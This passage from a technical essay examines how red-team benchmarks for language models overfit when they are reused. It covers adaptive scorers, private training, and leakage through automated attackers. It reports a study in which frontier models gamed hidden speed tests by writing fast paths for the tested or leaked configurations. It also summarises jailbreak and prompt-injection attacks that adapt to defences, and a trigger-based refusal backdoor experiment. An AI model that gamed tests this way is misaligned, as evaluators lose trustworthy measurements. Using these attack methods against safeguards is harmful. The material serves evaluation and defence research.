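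The privacy cost depends on how many times Thresholdout reports a disagreement, not on how many queries it answers. The whole exchange is (2B/(σn), 0)-differentially private however many times the developer gets a confirmation. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with suitable T and σ, all of m adaptive answers are within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, as long as the budget lasts and n is at least on the order of

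(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{ B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }

Up to a constant, the first factor is the number of items needed for m queries fixed in advance, and the second is the factor by which adaptivity increases that number. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n².

The training set can be any data, because it only supplies a first guess, which Thresholdout checks. But a defence that has learned to refuse the training attacks will often do worse on the holdout, and each query where this happens uses up budget. The organiser can reduce the number of these queries by taking the guess from another source, such as a separate development set, or by using a one-sided version that reacts only when the training result overstates the defence's performance by too much.

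The constants again make the theorem hard to apply in practice. For 100 queries, a budget of 10 disagreements, an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 14 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues say the parameter values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less noise in their own experiment.

That experiment simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. From these, she took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined their votes to predict the label. With an ordinary holdout, this classifier appeared to be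 over 63% accurate on both sets but did no better than chance on fresh data.

Dwork and colleagues then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout, with T set to 4 points and a noise parameter of 1 point. Over 100 repetitions, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the error that the threshold allows. In a second version, they made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Much less noise than the proof requires can therefore be enough to prevent overfitting, at least against this analyst and with a holdout 25 times the size of HarmBench's text set.

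Their other algorithm, SparseValidate, may suit small test sets better. It adds no noise, answers only yes/no questions, such as "does the holdout ASR exceed 5%?", and stops after B "yes" answers. Because few answers can be "yes", they carry less information than the same number of unrestricted answers. With 100 questions and at most five "yes" answers, there are about 79 million possible sequences, or 26 bits. By the feedback-bits bound, the final model's measured score on a 400-item test is then within 17 points of its true score, compared with 30 points for 100 unrestricted yes/no answers. That margin is still wide, but the guarantees that depend on noise give no useful bound for a test this small.

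### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt changed the goal so that a leaderboard only has to report the best score so far, not an accurate score for every submission. Their method, the Ladder, therefore avoids the limit of about n² adaptive questions, which applies only to a scorer that must answer every question accurately.

The organiser chooses a step size η. The Ladder computes each submission's score on the test set. If that score beats the displayed best by more than η, the Ladder displays it rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it displays the old best again. Suppose the displayed best ASR is 15% and the step is 5 points. A filter that scores 11% leaves the display at 15%, and its developer doesn't learn whether it scored 11% or 40%. A filter that scores 8% changes the display to 10%.

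The proof counts bits. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each new record improves on the last by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η records. Identifying the submission that set a record takes about log k bits, and its rounded value takes a few more. The whole history of the leaderboard therefore contains roughly log(k)/η bits, which permits an overfitting error of about √(log(k)/(ηn)). The step itself adds an error of up to η. Making the two errors equal gives η ≈ (log(k)/n)^(1/3), and Blum and Hardt's theorem bounds the leaderboard's error by a constant times

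(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Ten times as many submissions barely changes this bound, whereas the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows as √k. The weakness is that the bound shrinks only with the cube root of n. For n = 400 and k = 1,000, the expression is already about 0.32, or 32 percentage points, before any constant. With the theorem's constants and the best choice of η, the bound is about 49 points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 10 points would require about 43,000 test items. That is far fewer than the 270,000 needed to answer 1,000 questions accurately, but about a hundred times the size of common red-team sets.

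Red-team scores have an advantage here because they often start low. An organiser who starts the board at 20%, with a step of 5 points, can display at most four new records, so even 1,000 submissions produce only about 35 bits of feedback. On 400 items, the feedback-bits bound is then 19 points, plus the error from the step. That is still too loose for a developer choosing between filters that fail on 3% and 6% of requests.

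No method can get the error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even if developers choose all their models in advance. The Shaky Ladder, a later version that adds random noise, improves the error's dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), but nobody has closed the remaining gap to n^(−1/2).

For competitions, Blum and Hardt proposed a version with no step size to choose. It displays a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation, across those items, of the difference between the new submission's errors and the previous best's. For example, if two filters disagree on 20 of 400 requests, the new one has to do better on at least 13 of the 20. If the filters were equally accurate, this would happen by chance about 13% of the time, so the threshold is low. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for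 adaptivity or repeated testing.

The Ladder nevertheless did well in their simulated competition with 4,000 scored coin-flip labels. They adapted the majority-vote attack to it by combining only the submissions that set a record, since the others reveal nothing useful. The final score was no further from the true value than the best score from the same number of random guesses would be. Each record makes the next one harder to set by chance, so k random submissions produce only about log k records, too few for a majority vote to exploit.

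Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore the 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and its ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. A few neighbouring places in the top ten changed, but the differences between those submissions were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder did little harm to an honest competition. The test couldn't show much about whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, since that competition had no visible overfitting.

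The bound also assumes a single stream of feedback. If every team has its own Ladder, one person with several accounts can combine the feedback from all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that with M accounts, an error of τ requires a test set of size about M/τ³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Safety teams at one company that share a test set and discuss their results would be in much the same position as one entrant with several accounts.

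### Several ways to be the best

The Ladder works because only a few submissions can set a record, but this limit doesn't hold when a benchmark has several criteria. Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard that has d criteria and lets users ask for the best score under any weighting of them, such as 70% on one and 30% on another.

Frontier capacity measures how many records are possible. A score profile lists a model's result on every criterion, with lower numbers better. Frontier capacity is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new profile beats all the earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some allowed weighting of the criteria. The weighting can be different for each new profile.

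Their example has two criteria and three profiles, which we can read as failure rates on two hazards:

| Model | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Weighting under which it wins | Its score | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | (first entry) | | |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | half on each | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | all on hazard 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each new model beats the previous record by at least 0.1. On a leaderboard that weights the two hazards equally, only B would have beaten the best earlier score, because A and C both average 0.5.

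With a single criterion and a margin of 0.1, the sequence can contain at most 11 profiles. When users can weight the criteria freely, its maximum length grows exponentially with the number of criteria. This makes the problem as hard as answering every adaptive question. If each new model beats all the earlier ones under its own weighting, the best score under that weighting is the new model's score, so the leaderboard has to report every submission's score accurately, which the Ladder was designed to avoid.

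This is why the worst-case test size rises from the order of log k, for a fixed number of criteria, to √k once that number reaches some multiple of log k. In between, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Hiding the scores doesn't help much, because a developer can recover them even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner. She can find a model's score by binary search, comparing it with models whose scores she knows. The √k result also holds if users choose all the weightings before anyone submits a model.

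Allouah and Duchi also give a method, the Frontier Ladder, that comes close to these limits. For each submission, it checks whether the profile improves on the stored ones by a margin under at least one allowed weighting, since a profile that doesn't help under the current weighting may be the best under a later one. It adds noise to this check, much as Thresholdout does, and stores a noisy copy of each profile that passes. Frontier capacity limits how many profiles can pass, and so how much the method reveals. If the capacity is too large for this limit to help, the organiser can use a general private scorer and accept its √k scaling.

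The averages from their attacks with random mixtures of two models hide large differences between the four benchmarks. In the table, "scalar" means feedback with only overall records, and "Pareto" means feedback with results by criterion. A false winner is a final mixture that ranked first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Gap, scalar | Gap, Pareto | False winners, scalar | False winners, Pareto |
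|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61% | 100% |

The gaps are 90th percentiles, in percentage points. The effect of the feedback is clearest on HELM Lite. Under scalar feedback, the random mixtures almost never set a record, so the attacker learned practically nothing, whereas Pareto feedback gave the attacker results for about 13,000 of them.

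LiveBench, with 204 reused items, is closest in size to a red-team set. Scalar feedback on it revealed an average of about two mixtures per trial, yet the final mixture was a false winner 76% of the time. One of the two models in the mixtures already ranked first on the full benchmark, so the attacker needed little luck to reach first place.

The scalar rule in these tests was weaker than the Ladder because it counted any new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell from 56% to 8% under scalar feedback, but only from 93% to 67% under Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced false winners further, but eventually hid real improvements and made the displayed scores less accurate.

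A safety report that scores each hazard category separately also gives this richer kind of feedback, because a reader can use the scores to calculate the result under any weighting of the categories. Allouah and Duchi did not study such reports, and we can't use their theorem to calculate how much harm this feedback does with ten categories and a thousand tests, because it does not specify the constants.

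The harm also depends on how the developer uses the list. If she trades categories off, for example by accepting a little more fraud for much less malware, she is using many different weightings. Far fewer records are possible if she only looks for a new record in one category at a time. With ten categories and a margin of 0.1, the longest sequence then has 101 profiles, and the required test size reaches the √k scale only when the number of categories is comparable to the number of submissions.

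## Where the guarantees fail when the benchmark is also training data

Thresholdout, the Ladder and the other limited scorers protect a test set only if developers have no other way to learn about its items. Dwork and colleagues assume this condition in their first proof, which treats the developer's choices as private because she can access the data only through a private algorithm. Most red-team benchmarks are public files, so anyone can break the condition by downloading the requests and training on them.

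Suppose an organiser runs Thresholdout with 400 public requests as the holdout, and a developer has already trained her model to refuse all 400. Her training set and the holdout are now the same, so Thresholdout finds no gap between the model's average scores on the two and returns the training score, an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Further queries will return the same score and use hardly any of the budget. Adding noise to the score doesn't help, because if the model fails on 20% of fresh requests, a noisy answer centred on 0% is still about 20 points too low.

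The total privacy loss includes every use of the items, and ordinary training puts no limit on how much a single item can change the model. One ordinary training run on the items therefore voids the guarantee, however carefully the organiser limits the scores afterwards.

### Training privately on the items

A developer could try to fix this by making the training differentially private. The private procedure would then produce a whole model instead of a score, and the expected reuse gap would again be at most e^ε − 1, ignoring δ. That limit is about 5 percentage points for ε = 0.05 and about 65 for ε = 0.5. It exceeds 100 points once ε is above about 0.69, so it gives no guarantee at ε = 1.

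A second form of the bound is tighter when the measured ASR is low. Privacy limits the expected true ASR to at most e^ε times the expected measured ASR, plus δ. If the measured rate averages 2%, the true rate averages at most 5.4% for ε = 1 and 15% for ε = 2. But these are averages over many hypothetical test sets and training runs. For a single model, an average of 5.4% guarantees only that the chance of a true rate of 54% or higher is at most one in ten.

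The usual method of private training is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In the version that McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, the computer repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to do better on that example.
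3. Shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can pull the model too far.
4. Average the gradients and add normally distributed noise to every coordinate.
5. Update the model with the noisy average.

Accounting software works out ε from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of examples and the number of steps.

Large batches help a great deal, because averaging more examples reduces the noise needed to hide any one of them. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model this way at Google, averaging about 518,000 text sequences per step and reaching ε = 2.

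Suppose a developer averages the gradients from all 400 of HarmBench's text requests in a single step, limits each gradient to length 1, and wants ε = 0.05 with δ at one in 100,000. The noise must then have a standard deviation of about 0.3 in every coordinate. With a million adjustable parameters, the noise vector is nearly 300 times the average gradient's maximum length. Most of the noise points in irrelevant directions, but the developer has to take tiny steps to keep it from damaging the model, so the model learns very little from the requests. Mixing the requests into a larger training set makes the average steadier but doesn't strengthen their contribution to it.

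Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) mixed their data in this way in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They wanted a model to learn from 355 Wikipedia articles, and added 20,000 others because private training needs a large dataset. They then had the model write articles and measured what share of its claims the originals supported. For articles on recent AI systems, ordinary training raised the share from 32.9% to 37.7%, while private training at ε = 8 left it at 31.6%, no better than before. In this experiment, then, the model stopped learning at an ε still far too high for a useful guarantee, since ε = 8 allows the true ASR to be almost 3,000 times the measured one.

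Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained with differential privacy learns a fact only if the fact appears several times in the training data. A general habit, such as refusing requests for malware, recurs across many items, so the model should learn it more reliably despite the noise that this training adds.

Private training also reduces general ability. McKenna and colleagues estimate that for a given amount of computing, the best model size is typically at least ten times smaller with privacy than without. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The evidence on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is mixed. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that private fine-tuning cut a Gemma model's accuracy on three general benchmarks by 70%, 10% and 30%, but Ramesh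 and colleagues found no significant damage to their model's existing knowledge.

Private training may protect better in practice than the formula guarantees. Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training texts and found that it never continued a text verbatim or nearly verbatim. All the earlier, non-private Gemma models did so at a detectable rate. But this test detects only recitation, so a model could pass it and still be more reliable at refusing requests it trained on than new ones.

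### Near-copies

Differential privacy limits how much changing one item can affect the probability of an outcome, to a factor of at most e^ε. If the training data contain m near-copies of a request, removing the request's influence requires changing all m, which can multiply the probability by up to e^(mε). The privacy parameter for that request is therefore mε. With twenty near-copies, ε = 0.05 becomes 1, which makes the limit on the reuse gap useless.

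VaultGemma's privacy guarantee treats each copy of a repeated sequence separately, and a document could appear in the model's training data up to seven times. For a short document that appeared seven times, the effective ε is 14 rather than 2. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) recommends removing duplicates even from data meant for private training.

Automated attackers deliberately produce near-copies. If one writes 100 versions of each benchmark request, and the developer trains on all of them with ε = 0.05 per prompt, each request has an effective ε of 5. The developer can avoid this by treating a request and all its rewrites as one unit and limiting their combined influence on the model. But her 40,000 prompts then count as only 400 units, so the noise level is that of a 400-item training set.

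Test sets with many near-copies, such as AdvBench, pose a separate problem because the theory assumes independent items. In *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022) proved that privacy can still limit overfitting when items are only weakly dependent, and gave a matching example in which the protection fails. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) still described the correlated case as far less well understood than the independent one.

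### Leakage through the attacker

A defender can depend on a benchmark that was never in its training data, if the prompts it trained on came from an attacker tuned on that benchmark. Different benchmark requests would have produced a different attacker, different prompts and a different defender, so the benchmark is no longer an independent sample for testing that defender.

If the attacker was trained privately with respect to the benchmark, the post-processing property extends the privacy guarantee to everything made from the attacker's output, including the defender. Training only the defender privately doesn't provide this guarantee, because changing one benchmark request could change every prompt the attacker writes. The developer also has to keep the raw requests away from the attacker when it generates prompts. Many attack methods start from those requests, and private training of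 the attacker doesn't cover this second use of the benchmark.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's training items show in the text it writes. They randomly chose which marked records, called canaries, to add to a set of film reviews and a set of news articles, and repeated the added ones to make them easier to detect. Then they fine-tuned a model on each set, had it write new texts, and tried to tell from those texts alone which canaries it had trained on. Given one canary from the training data and one from outside, their method would pick the right one 71% of the time for reviews and 66% for news, compared with 50% for guessing. Canaries that resembled ordinary text left more trace than bizarre ones, even though the model had memorised the bizarre ones better. Plainly worded benchmark requests are closer to the canaries that resembled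 ordinary text.

A model can also score higher on a test because it was trained on the output of another model that had seen the answers. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a "teacher" on the answers to GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, then trained a small "student" to match the teacher's probabilities on medical exam questions. The student had never seen GPQA but scored 74% on it, while the same model without a contaminated teacher scored 26%, about the level of guessing. With reading-comprehension questions instead of medical ones, the student still scored 69%.

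That student saw the teacher's full probabilities, whereas a defender sees only an attacker's text. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, also tested students that learned from text alone. One small student's GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.3% after it trained on a GPQA-trained teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but stayed at 26.3% with a clean teacher. When the teachers wrote only sequences of numbers, the scores were 29.8% with the contaminated teacher and 28.3% with the clean one. The test has 198 questions, so the gap between the contaminated and clean teachers was ten questions in the first comparison and three in the second. These results come mostly from single training runs, and the three-question gap could easily be chance.

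In the same experiments, another hidden trait did not pass through text. The researchers trained teachers to refuse any prompt containing a secret trigger, and the teachers did so at least 98.5% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' text refused only 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than models with no such training. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the text never displayed the behaviour, so the students had nothing to learn from. Leakage seems more likely from an attacker tuned on a red-team benchmark, because its prompts repeatedly cover the benchmark's subjects.

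Developers already rely on trained attackers at large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes one that OpenAI used both to generate training prompts for GPT-5.6 and to evaluate models. Much of its work is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI built the attacker's training scenarios from ordinary tasks and tested it on an outside challenge with different goals and environments, so the challenge remained a fair test of the attacker. But when GPT-Red attacks GPT-5.6, a low attack success rate mainly shows that the model resists an attacker whose prompts it trained on.

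Attack prompts can also be reused across models. In *Active Attacks* (2025), an attacker is rewarded by a classifier that detects harmful answers, and the prompts it collects against one model also help safety-train models it never attacked. If someone tuned such an attacker on a benchmark and released its prompts, other developers who trained on them could end up with models that depend on the benchmark, even if they never used it directly.

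### When the right answer is always to refuse

If a test contains only harmful requests, the right response is always to refuse, so there are no unknown answers for the majority-vote attack to infer. A model that refuses everything gets an ASR of 0% on the first submission. Although this model is useless, it would also get 0% on fresh harmful requests, so it has no reuse gap and doesn't violate any bound on overfitting.

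A model can also reach 0% by recognising the items, refusing the requests it has seen and treating all others as it did before. This is overfitting, but the ASR on the reused items would be the same if the model had learned blanket refusal or good judgement. The figures in this table are invented to show the difference. "Harmless refused" is the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

| Model | ASR, reused items | Harmless refused, reused items | ASR, fresh items | Harmless refused, fresh items |
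|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Has memorised the harmful items | 0% | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| Judges requests well | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

The only good model ranks last by ASR on the reused items. Harmless requests reveal the first model's failure and fresh harmful requests reveal the second's, so a benchmark needs both. The harmless requests also have to cover the same topics as the harmful ones, as they do in JailbreakBench. Otherwise, a filter that blocks every mention of explosives would look precise if the harmless requests were about cooking.

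Adding harmless requests partly restores the conditions for the majority-vote attack, since the right answer now varies from item to item. This matters mainly for borderline requests, like the one about adult dating apps that Chouldechova and colleagues found among supposedly harmful ones, because anyone who reads the items can tell whether most of them are harmful. The "right" answer to a borderline request is the organiser's opinion, and a developer who keeps tuning to the score will gradually fit that opinion.

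In tests of prompt injection, the user makes a legitimate request, and the attack is in the material the agent reads while carrying it out. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an agent that refuses whenever it sees an attack may lower the attack success rate but fails the user. They therefore also measure how often the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack. OpenAI applied the same principle in training by rewarding the models that GPT-Red attacked both for resisting the attack and for finishing the original task.

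### Averages and the strongest attacker

The bounds on reuse hold even if the developer deliberately tries to game the benchmark, but they only cover an average over a fixed source of attacks, while security depends on the best attack someone can find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They conclude that defences should be judged by how they hold up against the strongest possible attacker.

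An average success rate can still be useful without a guarantee against the strongest attack. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot are far less capable than the strongest possible attacker, and a developer who knows roughly what they do can estimate how often they succeed. If they make a million attempts a month and 0.1% succeed, halving that rate prevents 500 successes a month. The developer can also calculate a margin of error for this average, but not for a claim about the strongest attack.

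The reply works when each success does a little harm and the harm adds up, as with spam. It is much weaker when a single success could be a disaster, because the average can be low even if one attack always works. If an attack is a share w of all attempts and the average ASR is a, its own ASR can be as high as a/w. An attack that accounts for 1% of attempts could therefore succeed every time while the average is 1%. Once people share the attack, more of them use it and the average rises.

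He et al. report both kinds of figure for their own defence. Across six adaptive attacks, the average ASR was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another, and no single attack reached 10%. But an attacker who tried all six on every task would succeed at a rate between the highest single rate and the sum of the six, which is 17.5% on the first model and 22.5% on the second.

Attackers who adapt are also not a fixed source of prompts, because the attacks they send depend on the defence they face. Prompts that worked against last year's model are therefore not a random sample of what this year's will meet. When He and colleagues tested existing defences on one model, the strongest attack's success rate averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had picked from the vulnerable cases, so some of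 the increase may come from that choice.

The theory can cover adaptive attackers if the tester fixes the attack procedure instead of the prompts. She might count a request as a failure if a particular attack program obtains the forbidden behaviour within 1,000 queries to the model under test. Each request then has a yes/no result, and the earlier formulas apply to the average, provided that nobody has tuned the program on the test requests. The resulting claim applies only to that program and query limit, but it accounts for adaptation to the defence.

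Testing with adaptive attacks means using fewer cases, since each result takes a whole attack instead of a single prompt. He and colleagues used 40 cases because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 21 percentage points, compared with 7 for the full set.

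## Experiments that optimise on one part of a benchmark and test on another

When a developer publishes a low attack success rate (ASR), outsiders seldom know which attacks it trained on or how often it consulted the test. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose what to optimise against and hold out part of the benchmark, so they can see how optimisation changed the score. If the two parts are random halves, the difference between their scores measures the reuse gap. The difference also includes distribution shift if the held-out items are of a different kind, such as an attack family missing from training.

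### Programs that are fast only on the test

The most detailed example concerns program speed, not safety. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, speed up programs for graphics processors. There were 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Each run went as follows:

1. The model received the task description, the best program so far and the results of the last attempt, and wrote a new version.
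2. The test system ran this version on a few visible configurations, such as particular data sizes, and measured its speed and correctness.
3. If the new version scored higher, it replaced the old one.
4. After 10 to 15 rounds, the system ran the final program on a hidden configuration that had played no part in the search.

In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. On the hidden configuration, 16 of these programs (30%) gave wrong answers, ran slower than the original or were less than 5% faster. Nobody had told the models to game the test, and the task descriptions asked for programs that work on any configuration.

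Gallego examined all 16 failures, along with four suspicious successes, and found four ways a program could depend on the test. Speeds in the table are multiples of the original program's speed.

| Problem | Example | Visible speed | Hidden speed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested case is fast | Claude wrote a fast path for the one parameter value that the visible configurations used | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
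| Untested cases give wrong answers | Gemini used a slightly wrong constant, which did no harm on the visible configurations | 36.5 | wrong answer | 2 |
| The method suits only the visible data | Gemini's program coped well with evenly spread data and badly with lopsided data | 6.9 | 1.0 | 3 |
| The program uses a leaked hidden setting | Gemini wrote a fast path for the hidden configuration, which the task description had named | 10.4 | 15.7 | 4 |

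Claude described its fast path as for "the benchmark case", but a program can overfit to a benchmark without such a path. In another run, Claude rewrote a shared subroutine and doubled the program's speed on the visible configurations. The hidden configuration used that subroutine five times as heavily, and the new program ran it at a third of the original speed. Over ten rounds of reasoning, Claude never mentioned the mode that the hidden configuration used.

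The 30% figure needs adjusting in both directions. Two of the 16 failures were harmless, because the hidden configuration already ran too close to the hardware's limit for any improvement to show. Four programs that used a leaked setting passed the hidden test and were counted as successes. Leaving out the harmless failures and adding the leaks gives 18 of 53, or 34%. With so few runs, either percentage could easily be off by ten points. Gallego ran each model once per task, on one type of chip, and presents the study as evidence that the problem occurs and of how it occurs, not as an estimate of how often. In a repeat of three runs, one visible gain did not recur, while another recurred through a different shortcut and failed on the hidden configuration by the same amount.

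Three task descriptions leaked the hidden configuration by mistake, and Gallego turned the mistake into an experiment. The models repeated these tasks with the leak and with every mention of the hidden configuration removed. All four leak-based shortcuts disappeared when the leak was removed. The overall share of programs that passed the hidden test stayed about the same, since a leak helps only when the hidden configuration differs enough from the visible ones. In one such case, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.3 times the original speed with the leak and 0.7 times without it, so the leak had concealed a real failure.

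Gallego draws six rules for designing hidden tests:

1. Check that the task description does not reveal the hidden test.
2. If the hidden setting comes from a short public list, assume that the model can guess it.
3. Don't rely on instructions that forbid gaming. One task prohibited fixing certain values in advance, so the winning program read the value while running and then chose its fast path.
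4. Search the code for special treatment of test values, but expect to miss cases like the rewritten subroutine.
5. Measure performance on the hidden test, not just correctness. Eight of the nine programs that were fast only on the tested case gave correct answers on the hidden one while running slower than the original.
6. Report why each failure happened as well as how many there were.

The rule about short public lists applies most directly to red teaming. Testers often hold out a well-known attack family, such as role-play, translation or encoding. A developer can guess these families and train on all of them without seeing the test. If she does, her low ASR is weak evidence of robustness to unpublished attacks. Gallego thinks the same failures are likely wherever solutions are code, as with some AI agents, but did not test this. The search for shortcuts in rule 4 has no simple equivalent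 for a model trained to refuse, because there is no readable code to search.

The experiment used too few visible configurations for the visible scores to certify these programs. Gallego's version of the feedback-bits bound requires about 530 for a margin of 10% of the score range, even if each of ten rounds reveals only whether the new program won. The experiment used about three and revealed exact speeds, which give more information than a win or loss.

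### Attackers trained on some of the requests

Automated attackers can overfit too. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested two defences on five open-weight models. Both train a model to treat a disguised harmful request as it treats the plain version. Activation training matches the model's internal activations across the two versions, and output training matches its written reasoning and answer.

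The researchers trained a separate attacker against each version of each model, using 15 harmful behaviours. They then tested it on those 15 and on 85 not used in its training, making 40 attempts at each behaviour and counting the behaviour as broken if any attempt worked. The table gives the percentage of behaviours broken, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. For the undefended models, the researchers published only the combined rate.

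| Model | Undefended, combined | Activation training, seen | Activation training, unseen | Output training, seen | Output training, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 (88–97) | 0 (0–20) | 1 (0–7) | 0 (0–20) | 1 (0–7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 (96–100) | 0 (0–20) | 0 (0–4) | 20 (7–45) | 31 (22–42) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 (96–100) | 0 (0–20) | 14 (8–24) | 60 (36–80) | 31 (22–42) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 (84–92) | 47 (25–70) | 30 (21–41) | 53 (30–75) | 58 (47–68) |
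| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 (92–99) | 0 (0–20) | 0 (0–4) | 67 (42–85) | 6 (3–13) |

If the attackers had generally overfitted, they would have done better on the behaviours they trained on than on unseen ones. They did better on the seen behaviours in three of the ten comparisons and worse in five, and the other two were ties. With only 15 seen behaviours, the intervals are wide, and even an attacker that scored zero could have a true success rate of 20%. The intervals don't overlap in only one comparison, Phi-4-reasoning with output training, where the attacker succeeded on 67% of the seen behaviours and 6% of the unseen ones.

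A gap that large would make a published ASR hard to interpret. If researchers trained an attacker on a benchmark's requests and tested it on the same requests, the 67% would greatly overstate how well it handles new ones. But the 6% could make the defence look stronger than it is, because people who attack a model usually know what they want from it and can train on that. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the seen behaviours as the harder test of the defence. Their combined figure for this model, 15%, doesn't give the success rate for either seen or new requests.

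They ran a similar comparison for prompt injection, with 100 seen and 108 unseen examples. This time they also published separate rates for the undefended models, which differ by at most about 3 points between seen and unseen examples. For the defended models, the largest difference is 11 points. Transfer was easier in this test because only the user's task changed, while the attacker's goal was always to make the model begin its reply with a particular word.

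Changing the attacker made far more difference than changing the examples. On Qwen3-8B with output training, fixed attacks on these 208 examples succeeded 2.5% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded on 95.0% of the examples used to train it and 94.4% of unseen ones. The trained attacker had eight tries per example, whereas the 2.5% is an average over single tries, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Changing the attacker also reversed the ranking of two defences. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks succeeded less often against output training than against activation training (27.6% versus 39.3%), but trained attackers succeeded more often against output training on unseen examples (57.4% versus 37.0%). A developer who chose between them by the fixed benchmark would have picked the defence that was weaker against trained attackers.

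### Defences trained without the attacks they face

Some defences transfer very well to attack families missing from their training. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) leave a model's weights unchanged and train a defence that strengthens or weakens the output of some of its attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another. They trained one version on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. They then tested five models on 2,115 new harmful prompts, divided equally among plain requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. The models rejected 96.4% on average, an ASR of 3.6%.

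The undefended models already rejected about 71% of attacks, so the defence stopped roughly seven out of eight of those that would otherwise have worked. The defended models still answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests. They wrongly refused 10.3% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 8.6% for the undefended models. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on 30 examples, some of them jailbreaks, produced a similar rejection rate of 96.1%, but those models answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests.

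Memorised requests can't explain this result. The harmful prompts came from four public benchmarks, at least three of which share material, but the 15 training requests could match only a small part of the test set unless that set was full of near-copies. Obidov and colleagues also introduced a subtler leak by tuning the method's settings on a validation set that included two of the eight jailbreak families, but the defence did about as well on the other six.

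The eight families use only three general mechanisms. Six search for strings of text that weaken the model's refusal, one uses prompts written by people, and one uses prompts that a language model rewrites. If we drop the plain requests and count each mechanism once, the ASR rises from 3.6% to about 5%, so the result does not depend on counting one mechanism six times. But no family in the test uses ciphers or translations, which hide the harmful request more thoroughly.

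Obidov and colleagues reran two of the attacks directly against the defended models, so that the attacks could adapt to the defence. The attack success rate (ASR) rose to 14.8%, from 5.3% with fixed prompts from the same two attacks, but stayed well below the 40.8% for undefended models. The defence lost much less than most of those that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, although those attacks were different and probably stronger.

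### How different were the omitted families?

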